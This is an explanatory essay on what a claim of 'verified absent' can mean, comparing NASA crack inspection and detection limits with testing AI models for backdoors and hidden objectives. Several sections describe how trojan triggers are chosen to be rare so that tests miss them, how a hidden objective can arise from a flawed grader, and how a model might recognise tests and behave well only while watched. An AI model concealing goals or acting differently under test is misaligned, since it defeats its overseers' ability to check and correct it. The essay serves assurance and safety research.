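# Verifying the absence of hidden goals, backdoors and latent defects in spacecraft and AI systems

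## What a claim of absence says

A spacecraft or an AI model can pass every test its developers have and still contain a fault that none of them has seen. In a spacecraft, the fault might be a crack in a tank wall, an electronic part that will fail early, or a scrap of material left inside a pipe. In an AI model, it might be a backdoor, meaning behaviour that somebody planted and that stays dormant until a particular input appears, or an objective that the developers never intended and that the model does not disclose. Somebody eventually has to sign a statement that the system is free of such faults, or free enough, and people can mean quite different things by that statement.

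Someone has to sign off on a satellite before the evidence of its quality is available. *Satellite Acquisitions* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that an agency can determine a satellite's quality only after launch, when a defect may be impossible to repair. GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) reviewed 21 American space and missile programmes and found problems with the quality of parts in every one.

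### Presence and absence

Discussions of the logic of claiming absence usually start with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The notes are dated August 1969 (the 1970 text is a second edition), and the same sentence appears in Dijkstra's *Structured programming*, a short working paper from that month.

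The remark depends on a difference in how two claims are proved. One failing input is enough to prove that some input makes a program fail. To prove that no input makes it fail, a tester has to try every input, or somebody has to prove that the untried ones will work too, because each passed test rules out only one input.

Dijkstra's example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware has made that circuit testable. At a billion multiplications a second, trying every pair takes about seven months on one machine and a few hours on a thousand. But two 64-bit integers make some 10^38 pairs, which would take around 10^22 years at the same speed. A language model with a vocabulary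 of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has even more possible inputs, about 10^47 for prompts of just ten tokens.

Dijkstra argued that a multiplier circuit must be correct for every pair of inputs, even though it will receive almost none of them in use, because nobody knows in advance which few it will receive. His reasoning is sound for a multiplier, but it has a troubling consequence for backdoors, where one person does know which input is coming.

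Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) proposes studying a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. The aim is to be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, so that reasoning covers the cases nobody runs. Dijkstra wanted programmers to construct the program and the proof together, so that the structure would support the argument. He did not propose to do this for arbitrary existing programs. Nobody composes the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) with a proof in mind, so AI developers are left with the kind of program his proposal did not cover.

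A proof also needs a definition of failure. The multiplier fails when it gives a wrong product. Nobody has an equally clear rule for deciding, from a single answer from a language model, whether a hidden objective produced it.

A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, objects that the remark is not literally true. If a function has finitely many inputs and somebody tries them all, testing has shown absence, and even with infinitely many inputs, testing shows whether the function works on the ones tried. That is correct, though it helps more with software than with hardware, since a part can pass a test and crack days later. A lecturer at the University of Washington called the remark accurate but "largely immaterial", because the objective of testing is to build confidence, even in safety-critical applications.

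This seems right as a description of what engineers do, but it leaves open how much confidence they have earned, and in what. Confidence in the parts does not carry over to the whole. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of something like p^N. This treats the components' faults as independent. If a thousand components are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the assembly has about a 37% chance of being correct.

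### Three kinds of hidden defect

A latent defect is a fault that is already present in a system but has not yet shown itself in any inspection, test or use. NASA (2018) defines the term more narrowly, covering only physical conditions of an item, and adds that the defect went unnoticed either because people failed to apply a relevant inspection or test or because no available one could have revealed it. More care would have helped only in the first case. A defect that gets past every inspection and test meant to catch it is called an escape.

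Foreign object debris is material left inside hardware where it does not belong, such as a metal shaving, a loose screw or a tool. The US Air Force launched its Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellite in August 2010, and it had still not reached its intended orbit when GAO reported ten months later. Something had blocked a propellant line, most likely a small piece of cloth left in it during manufacture. The Air Force said a worker could have put the cloth there deliberately, to keep impurities out while the line was disconnected for a repair.

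*FOD Prevention at NASA-Marshall Space Flight Center* (Lowrey, 2010) lists other hazards to spacecraft and launch vehicles besides blocked lines. (FOD stands for foreign object debris, and also for the damage it causes.) Debris can start a fire inside a liquid propellant system, interfere with valves and pumps, or short an electrical connector. It can also shake loose during launch, so a screw that was harmless on the ground may cause damage in flight.

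Latent defects come from careless work, bad design or ordinary wear, and nothing actively hides them. A crack is hard to find because it is tiny, sealed in or somewhere nobody thought to look, but it does not change when an inspector is present.

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is inserted deliberately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a trojan as a malicious modification that is difficult to detect and may appear harmless, but that can alter a model's intended function when an attacker sends a signal. This signal, called the trigger, can be an input pattern, a phrase or a situation. In NIST's image-recognition example, an attacker tampers with the training so that the model gives any picture containing a square of white pixels the label the attacker wants, but labels other pictures correctly. The attacker may do this by slipping examples into the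 training data or by interfering directly with the model or its training process.

NIST adds that for such an attack to be effective, the trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that the model keeps working well and users do not become suspicious. Unlike the piece of cloth, which ended up out of sight by accident, the trigger is chosen by an attacker because ordinary tests will not contain it, and the attacker can take published detection methods into account. However, the concealment is mostly finished before the inspector arrives, because once the attacker has handed the model over, the backdoor is as fixed as the weights.

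A hidden objective is an aim that steers a model's behaviour, that its developers did not intend and that the model does not disclose. It can arise without an attacker or anyone else choosing it. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on scores from an automatic grader, which scores confident answers slightly higher than correct ones. Because training strengthens whatever earns high scores, the model could end up aiming for high scores from the grader. Correct answers also score well most of the time, so the model would look like a good assistant in ordinary tests.

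Such an objective may go unnoticed merely because nobody has tested the model in situations where the answer that wins approval is wrong. A more capable model might be able to tell a test from real use and, if passing serves its aim, behave well until the test ends. Unlike a crack or a simple backdoor, this kind of concealment can adapt to the inspection while it is under way. The division by origin is also not strict, since an attacker could deliberately train a hidden objective into a model, and researchers do much the same to create models to practise on.

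### Access, misses and false alarms

An inspector's access to a model limits what she can learn about it. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets her read all the model's weights. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of NIST's classification, uses the same terms for attackers, describing white-box attackers as having full knowledge of a system and black-box attackers as having limited access.

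An inspector can have white-box access to a system without understanding it. Dijkstra worked with program text that a person had written in a language designed for people to read. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and the inspector has to work out what any of them do.

Any practical test makes two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of defective items that it passes as clean, which is one minus the probability of detection. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags as defective. Many tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A test that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much without the other.

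The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a standard way to show the trade-off. It plots the share of defective items caught against the share of clean items flagged as the threshold moves. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random defective item higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many defects at the threshold used in practice.

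To measure a miss rate, testers need items they know are defective. In AI research these are often model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The measured rate holds for flaws like the planted ones, but it may not hold for a real defect that is of another kind or better hidden.

A miss rate is also easy to confuse with the chance that an item that passed is defective. If a test misses one defect in ten and every item in a batch is defective, then every item that passes is defective. Judging a particular item that passed therefore also requires an estimate of how common the defect was before testing. There are reasonable grounds for such an estimate when a factory has made thousands of similar parts, but there may be none for a new AI model.

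### Three readings of "verified absent"

With this in hand it is possible to say what somebody might mean by declaring a system verified free of a defect:

- (a) None exists.
- (b) The chance that one exists, or the rate at which such defects occur, is below a stated number.
- (c) One may exist, but any that the checks could have missed is too small or too well contained to do harm.

"None exists" is a claim of absence in Dijkstra's sense. One counterexample refutes it, and only an exhaustive trial or a proof establishes it. Both are conceivable for the multiplier. For a large neural network, an exhaustive trial is infeasible, and there are proofs that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored models from models without backdoors.

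A claim that states a probability of absence is weaker than a claim of complete absence, and often more honest. In a reliability practice on meteoroids and space debris, NASA tells designers to give a spacecraft's outer surfaces a 95 percent probability of no mission-critical failure from particle impact. This concerns damage in flight rather than manufacturing defects, but the form of the claim is the same. The designers openly accept up to a one-in-twenty chance of failure, so a single failed mission does not refute their claim.

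A claim of absence that includes a number needs to specify what the number measures. For an AI model, it could be the share of inputs on which the model misbehaves or the chance that the model has a backdoor. The share can be tiny even when a backdoor is almost certain, because attackers pick rare triggers. A model that misbehaves on only one input in a billion is still unsafe if that input is a phrase that someone can type at will. Random testing estimates the share of inputs, but buyers mostly want to know whether the model has a backdoor.

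The claim that any remaining defect is harmless has the best record in structural engineering. It requires a detection limit, which is the smallest defect that an inspection has been shown to find with a stated probability and confidence, and an argument that anything smaller will stay harmless for as long as the structure is in service. Sometimes the argument is about how the structure would fail rather than the size of the defect. NASA defines "leak before burst" as a failure mode in which engineers can show that any initial flaw in a pressure vessel will grow through the wall and cause a leak before the vessel can burst. Engineers who show this are claiming that a flaw would end in a leak, not that the wall has no flaws. A leak is usually much better than an explosion, though not if the vessel holds something toxic.

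Language models have no obvious equivalent of crack length. A one-word trigger can set off behaviour as bad as a fifty-word trigger can, and a change to a few weights is not obviously safer than a change to many. The remaining option is containment, which means restricting what the model can reach so that a backdoor or hidden objective the inspectors missed can do little harm. Anyone relying on containment has to show that the restrictions hold against the model's worst behaviour, and the behaviour seen in testing is a poor guide to that.

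Real claims often mix the readings. Suppose an inspection finds nine in ten of the cracks exactly as long as its detection limit. An engineer who then declares that any remaining crack is too short to matter is also relying on the probability that a longer crack was present and the inspection missed it.

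## What a run of clean tests can show

If a system never fails in many test runs, some failure rates become hard to believe, though it could still fail. A short calculation shows which rates these are.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the system fails a test drawn at random from some set of conditions. If the tests are independent, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A system with p = 1% passes 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that p is below 1%. It passes 300 in a row only about 5% of the time.

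To bound p, the probability that a single test fails, after n clean tests, the tester picks a tolerance, by convention 5%, and rejects every value of p that would have made a clean run less likely than that. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, it is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

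The 95% describes the procedure. If p is above 3/n, a tester who follows this rule will wrongly declare it to be below 3/n less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system is below the bound also depends on how plausible the different values of p were before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours of operation instead of tests. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so after t clean hours we can be 95% confident that λ is at most about 3/t. Showing that the rate is no higher than one failure in 10^9 hours therefore takes about 3 × 10^9 clean hours, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, it takes 340 years.

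### Life-critical software

Engineers do face targets like this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft. They point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults, and the certification guidance for airborne software gave no number for them, on the ground that no available method could support one.

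In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish this level of reliability for life-critical real-time software.

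Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether developers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Returns diminish because developers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

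The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Testing for independence runs into the original problem that rare failures are unlikely to show up in tests. If coincident failures occur once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing will most likely show none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

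Butler and Finelli themselves give an exception to this conclusion. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour mission contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. That left more doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle" (whatever decides whether an output is correct).

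A more basic reply is that nobody evaluates software from test results alone. Engineers also know who wrote it, by what method, and how similar products have performed, and they can combine this evidence with the test results in a Bayesian argument. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer this approach, calculated that an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore one half, so this observer would still need to see 10^9 hours without a failure to reach a median time to failure of 10^9 hours.

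A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10^6 hours after only 10^3 hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts. A development method's track record rarely justifies such a belief. If we start from ignorance and treat projects as independent trials, n successes in n projects give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 92% after ten successes. They found that combining a good record with clean tests helps, but not dramatically. This is a strong argument against claims of a 10^-9 failure rate, but a much weaker one against a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, which a few thousand clean tests can support without relying on a prior.

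Their 2011 retrospective distinguishes the probability that software has no faults, which they call the probability of perfection, from the rate at which faulty software fails. Good practice and proofs of correctness are evidence that software has no faults, but they are not direct evidence about the failure rate. The distinction matters for planted defects because whether a model has a backdoor is also a question about whether a fault exists.

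### What a clean scan is worth

Bayes' rule answers that question for any procedure that labels an item "clean" or "suspect". Let π be the chance of a defect before the scan, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance of a defect is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Suppose 1% of items are defective, and a scan misses 20% of defective items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a batch of 100,000 items, 1,000 are defective and 200 of those pass. Of the 99,000 sound items, 94,050 pass. So 200 of the 94,250 items that pass are defective, and a clean scan cuts the chance of a defect from 1% to about 0.2%.

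Now suppose the detector flags defective items at the same 5% rate as sound ones. Then 950 of the 95,000 items that pass are defective, so a passing item still has a 1% chance of being defective, just as it would if the inspector had flagged items at random.

A clean result multiplies the odds of a defect by m/(1 − f), which is 0.21 in the first example. If a model had a 50% chance of containing a backdoor before the same scan, a clean result would leave a 17% chance, which few buyers would accept.

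The miss rate, m, is often unknown. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, the chance of a defect after a clean result is somewhere between 0.05% and 0.95%. An inspector who thinks 5% and 90% equally likely should use their average, 47.5%, which gives a 0.5% chance. Nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the possibility that the detector is bad. How much a clean result can show therefore depends on what is known about the miss rate.

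Repeating a scan helps only if the second pass could catch what the first missed. A deterministic detector run twice on the same weights gives the same result. Two detectors with these error rates and independent mistakes would lower the 1% to about 0.05%.

### When the assumptions fail

A run of ordinary tests is also a scan. Its miss rate is (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of test inputs that trigger the defect and n is the number of tests. The run raises no false alarms if the testers judge the outputs correctly. The miss rate can be close to zero or close to one, depending on the assumptions behind the formula.

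The tests have to reflect the conditions in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew at the time how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for a different one. If an AI developer tests on last year's questions, the resulting bound may not hold for the questions users ask this year.

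A lack of independence between tests is harder to notice. Suppose a tester produces 3,000 prompts by inserting different names into 30 templates. If a failure depends on the template rather than the name, she has effectively run only 30 tests, and her bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Unrecognised failures also weaken the result. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The formula also holds only if p is the same in testing as in use. If a model recognises tests and behaves well until they end, p is zero during testing, and no number of tests will reveal how the model behaves in use.

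Clean tests do not predict how a backdoored model will behave in use, even if the model cannot recognise a test, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Suppose the trigger for a backdoor in such a model is three particular tokens in a row, and a tester uses prompts of 100 random tokens. The chance of a match at any one position is 1 in 48,262^3, or about 1 in 10^14. The trigger could start at 98 positions in each prompt, so about one prompt in 1.1 trillion contains it.

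A billion prompts have less than a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, so even if every response is clean, a 1% prior probability of a backdoor stays at about 1%. If the trigger is five tokens long, about one prompt in 3 × 10^21 contains it, and a tester running a million prompts a second would need about 86 million years on average to hit one.

A trigger made of common words in a natural order would turn up much sooner in real prompts than in random tokens, but an attacker can avoid such phrases. The zero-failure bound still holds, though only for random prompts. After a billion clean ones, at most about three in a billion random prompts cause the bad behaviour.

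### Estimating outputs that nobody has observed

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output without having to observe it in ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tested such methods on three transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words, and chose target tokens that a model produces on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

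One family of methods, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to produce the target, then corrects for having done so. If an input is made a million times more likely to be drawn, a hit on it counts as a millionth of a hit. The other family, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better of its two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

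Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, but it has to find at least one input that produces the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, although the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would fail in the same way on a backdoor whose trigger is hard enough to find.

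Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this failure is common on the same benchmark. For the rarest targets, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's raw outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor of a real model would not have those probabilities, so the unadjusted comparison is more informative for an auditor.

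Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, drops those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, shifts the copies slightly at random and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10^-9. The method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which overestimated the rarest targets most. But its errors varied more from token to token, and the older method scored better when underestimates were heavily penalised. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

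Both papers use tiny models, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu say that their sampler may reach activations that no real text produces, and they call the method diagnostic, not a form of safety certification. The reference values are also unreliable for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion runs give only about four hits for an event of probability 10^-9. The five-token trigger above is more than a trillion times rarer than that, so nobody could check an estimate of its probability by brute force.

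A model that picks its words at random can refuse the same prompt a thousand times and give a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often this happens for a given prompt. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but testers still have to supply the prompt.

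In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They put the ten highest values on a scale where extreme values should fall along a straight line, then fit the line and extend it to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. In one experiment they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking for instructions to make it.

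Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

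The team tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, and always to prompts of the same kind as those they had sampled. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. A backdoor would be even harder to forecast, because the method uses moderately bad prompts to predict how bad the worst ones will be. If a model behaves perfectly on every prompt without the trigger, the ten highest values in the sample are all zero, and the method has no trend to extrapolate.

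## Crack inspection with a known detection limit

Engineers can measure how often an inspection misses cracks in metal by trying it on specimens with known cracks. NASA relies on such measurements in fracture control, the rules it imposes on all crewed spacecraft to prevent cracks from causing a catastrophe. NASA's handbook on the subject describes fracture control as a process for accepting the risk from any undetected flaws.

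Engineers assume that a part has a crack about as large as the inspection could miss and show that the part will survive it, so nobody has to claim that the part has no cracks. NASA's *Fracture Control Requirements for Spaceflight Hardware* (2024) applies this approach to fracture-critical parts, whose failure from a crack could kill someone or destroy a major national asset. A part counts as fracture critical unless its developer can show otherwise.

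### Measuring the detection limit

A probability-of-detection study starts with pieces of metal that contain known cracks, which technicians usually grow by loading the metal repeatedly. Inspectors then examine the pieces without knowing where the cracks are. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic Components* (2019) covers inspection with X-rays, ultrasound, dye that seeps into surface cracks, magnetic particles that gather at them, and eddy currents, which a coil induces in the metal and cracks disturb.

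The detection limit is the crack size for which the results support a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence, or "90/95". The smallest demonstration that can support this uses 29 cracks of about the same size, and the inspector has to find them all. If her true probability of detection were only 90%, she would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 0.047, which is below the 5% allowed. With 28 cracks the probability is 0.052, which is too high. This is the zero-failure bound again, with missed cracks in place of failed tests. If she misses one crack, the demonstration needs 46 cracks.

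Even good inspectors often fail this demonstration. An inspector who finds 95% of cracks of a given size has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, and one who finds 99% has a 75% chance. Inspectors who want to pass will therefore choose a crack size that they almost never miss. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt, because an inspector whose true detection rate is 90% has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The specimens also need areas without cracks, to measure false alarms.

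Larger studies use cracks of many sizes. Analysts fit a curve of detection probability against crack size and find the size at which the curve's lower confidence limit reaches 90%. Specimens are expensive, and *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration for Signal-Response Nondestructive Evaluation Methods* (Koshti and Parker, 2021) covers demonstrations that use few of them, for inspections that record a measured signal instead of a yes or no.

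NASA publishes a table of standard crack sizes that most trained and certified inspectors should be able to find at the 90/95 level. Inspectors have to demonstrate their ability in a test only if they claim to find smaller cracks or if they use a nonstandard method.

### Where the standard sizes came from

The standard sizes date from the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1970s. According to NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes Used in Spacecraft* (2022), nobody had rigorously explored their origin until a NASA team tried out a new way of measuring detection and found inconsistencies it could not explain. (NDE stands for nondestructive evaluation, which means inspecting a part without damaging it.)

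*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced some of the crack sizes in the standards to a 1973 analysis in which C.R. Bishop of Rockwell International used more than 400 flaws. Other sizes came from undocumented engineering judgement or unidentified data. None of the standards that repeated the sizes cited their sources.

Bishop had tried to find crack sizes that 95% of inspectors could detect at the 90/95 level. When the team reanalysed his data with modern methods, it found mathematical errors and a tendency for his methods to overstate inspectors' ability. In most cases, the sizes in NASA's table do not meet Bishop's aim on the original Shuttle data.

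William Prosser, who led the team, said that the sizes were still somewhat conservative, though less so than NASA had believed. NASA had used them for about half a century without failures. That record is good evidence that the whole system of design margins and inspections works, but weaker evidence that the sizes are correct. If few parts contain cracks near the detection limit, missing more of those cracks than the table implies will rarely cause a failure.

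Some of the old sizes could also be too cautious. The X-ray sizes are still based on tests with film, although inspectors now use digital detectors, and Prosser's team wondered whether designers were adding unnecessary weight as a result. The survey led NASA to write its first documented method for setting a standard size.

### Surviving the crack that inspectors might miss

Once engineers know the detection limit, they assume that the part contains a crack that could have escaped the inspection, in the worst location and orientation. They list every significant load the part will experience, including loads from ground tests, and calculate how much the crack will grow.

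A common formula for this is the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles. ΔK is the range of the stress intensity, which measures how severely the load stresses the metal at the crack's tip, and C and m are constants measured for the material. A longer crack has a higher stress intensity under the same load, so the crack grows faster as it lengthens. Small errors in the estimated stress cause larger errors in the predicted growth rate. If m is 3 and the real stress is 10% higher than the estimate, the crack grows a third faster than predicted.

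For this reason NASA requires the part to survive four service lifetimes without a hazardous leak or a fracture. The factor of four also covers the natural scatter in crack growth, because analysts use average growth rates for the material. For a part that faces only one significant load, such as a single firing, NASA instead accepts a margin of 1.4 on the stress intensity at which the crack would cause failure. Engineers can also test parts that already contain cracks, and must do so when the available calculations are not valid for the part.

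A part's critical initial flaw size is the size of the largest starting crack it can survive under these rules. If the detection limit is no larger than this, the inspection will probably find any crack too large for the part to survive.

The chance of missing a dangerous crack depends on the gap between the detection limit and the critical crack size. If both are 2 mm, an inspector might miss a dangerous crack of 2.1 mm almost one time in ten. If the critical size is 6 mm instead, she is much less likely to miss a dangerous crack, because larger cracks are usually easier to find. The 90/95 figure doesn't show this extra protection.

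NASA applies stricter rules to a crack that inspectors have found than to one that is only assumed. Manufacturers normally repair or scrap the part. If they want to fly it anyway, they must use upper limits for the crack's size and growth rate, and lower limits for the material's strength, instead of averages. This is reasonable because the assumed crack, which is placed in the worst possible location, probably doesn't exist.

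For some parts, a proof test can replace the inspection. Engineers load the part beyond what it will face in service, and if it survives, it had no crack large enough to break it at that load. They have to calculate this size for the toughest metal the part could plausibly be made of, because tougher metal can survive the test with a larger crack. They also have to allow for cracks that grew during the test. Apollo engineers used this approach for pressure vessels in 1966, but engineers on the reusable Shuttle had to find cracks too small for a proof test to reveal. NASA notes that few parts suit a simple proof test.

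### Dropping an inspection that rarely finds anything

SpaceX suggested that NASA might let it skip some crack inspections, because they took time and money and had rarely found anything. *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE) Fracture Control Requirements* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025), developed for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, presents a way to estimate the added risk and tries it on SpaceX's records. A short NASA bulletin, *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE*, brought the work to a wider audience in 2026.

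SpaceX argued that an inspection adds no reliability if there are no dangerous cracks to find, but nobody knows in advance which parts have none. Leser and colleagues write the chance of failure as the product of three probabilities: that a dangerous crack exists, that the inspection misses it, and that the part then fails. Without an inspection, the second probability is one. Dropping an inspection that catches 90% of dangerous cracks therefore makes failure ten times as likely, and dropping one that catches 99% makes it a hundred times as likely. The risk may still be acceptable if dangerous cracks are rare enough, so the team used the inspection records to estimate how rare they are.

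The records covered eddy-current inspections of machine-drilled bolt holes. The first search returned 54,807 inspections, more than 2% of them rejections. The team removed duplicates, incomplete forms and holes that SpaceX was not proposing to stop inspecting. It also dropped the first two of the five years of records, when SpaceX had not yet standardised its reporting and was changing its drawings more often. This left 33,630 holes in three part designs.

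Inspectors had initially rejected 85 of these holes. Workers honed them to remove surface blemishes, and five failed a second inspection. Honing had removed too much metal from a sixth to tell whether it had been cracked, so the team counted it as a crack. Cleaning the data and counting only these six cases cut the rejection rate from over 2% to about 0.02%, so the result depends heavily on those decisions.

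If the expected number of cracks were 11.8, six or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time, so 11.8 is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Dividing 11.8 by 33,630 gives 0.035% per hole, which Leser and colleagues report as 0.04%. The database did not record crack sizes, so the team cautiously assumed that every detectable crack would cause a failure, which gives a reliability of 0.9996. At the same rejection rate, even unlimited inspections would raise this figure only to about 0.9998.

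The 0.9996 that NASA's bulletin calls a structural reliability applies to a single hole, and each part has around 100. If cracks occur independently and a crack in any hole would cause the part to fail, the same bound allows a failure probability of about 3.5% per part, rather than the 0.04% a programme manager might infer from the bulletin. The real risk is probably much lower than 3.5%, since many detectable cracks would not break the part.

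NASA assumes that a part meeting all its fracture requirements has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but it does not usually test this. Supporting that figure with inspection records would take about three million inspections with no cracks. Leser and colleagues suggest that more than 5,000 inspections might support a failure probability below 0.1%, if fewer than 0.02% of them find flaws. The bulletin pairs the 5,000 minimum with a rejection rate of 0.04%, but two cracks in 5,000 inspections give an upper bound of about 0.13%, which is above the 0.1% target.

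*NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, a summary from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, suggests that some reductions in inspection may be possible "without substantially increasing risk". Leser and colleagues, however, expect dropping an inspection to raise the risk even when a large database contains no cracks.

The estimate also applies to future parts only if the manufacturing process stays the same. If the process changed, the team would have to start collecting data again. SpaceX verified its own process control, and the NASA team did not independently review it. Inspection is one way a manufacturer would notice that the process had drifted, so dropping it makes the estimate's main assumption harder to check.

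All six cracks were in one part design, which accounted for 12,118 of the holes. If all three designs had the same crack rate and cracks occurred independently, the chance of all six being in a single design would be about 0.4%. Leser and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether combining the designs was a mistake, and that in practice such a pattern would call for closer examination. Either the designs have different crack rates or the cracks occurred in clusters, and both possibilities make the simple bound less reliable than it looks.

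### Flaws without specimens

A detection limit applies to the kinds of flaw in the specimens used to establish it. Iowa State University's reference page *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compiles some of NASA's sizes. It traces them to fatigue cracks in flat panels of one aluminium alloy and describes them as plausible rather than definite. An engineer who applies them to a curved part in another metal has to argue that inspectors would detect cracks equally well in that part. The way technicians make the flaws also matters, because a machine-cut notch may produce a different signal from a natural crack of the same size.

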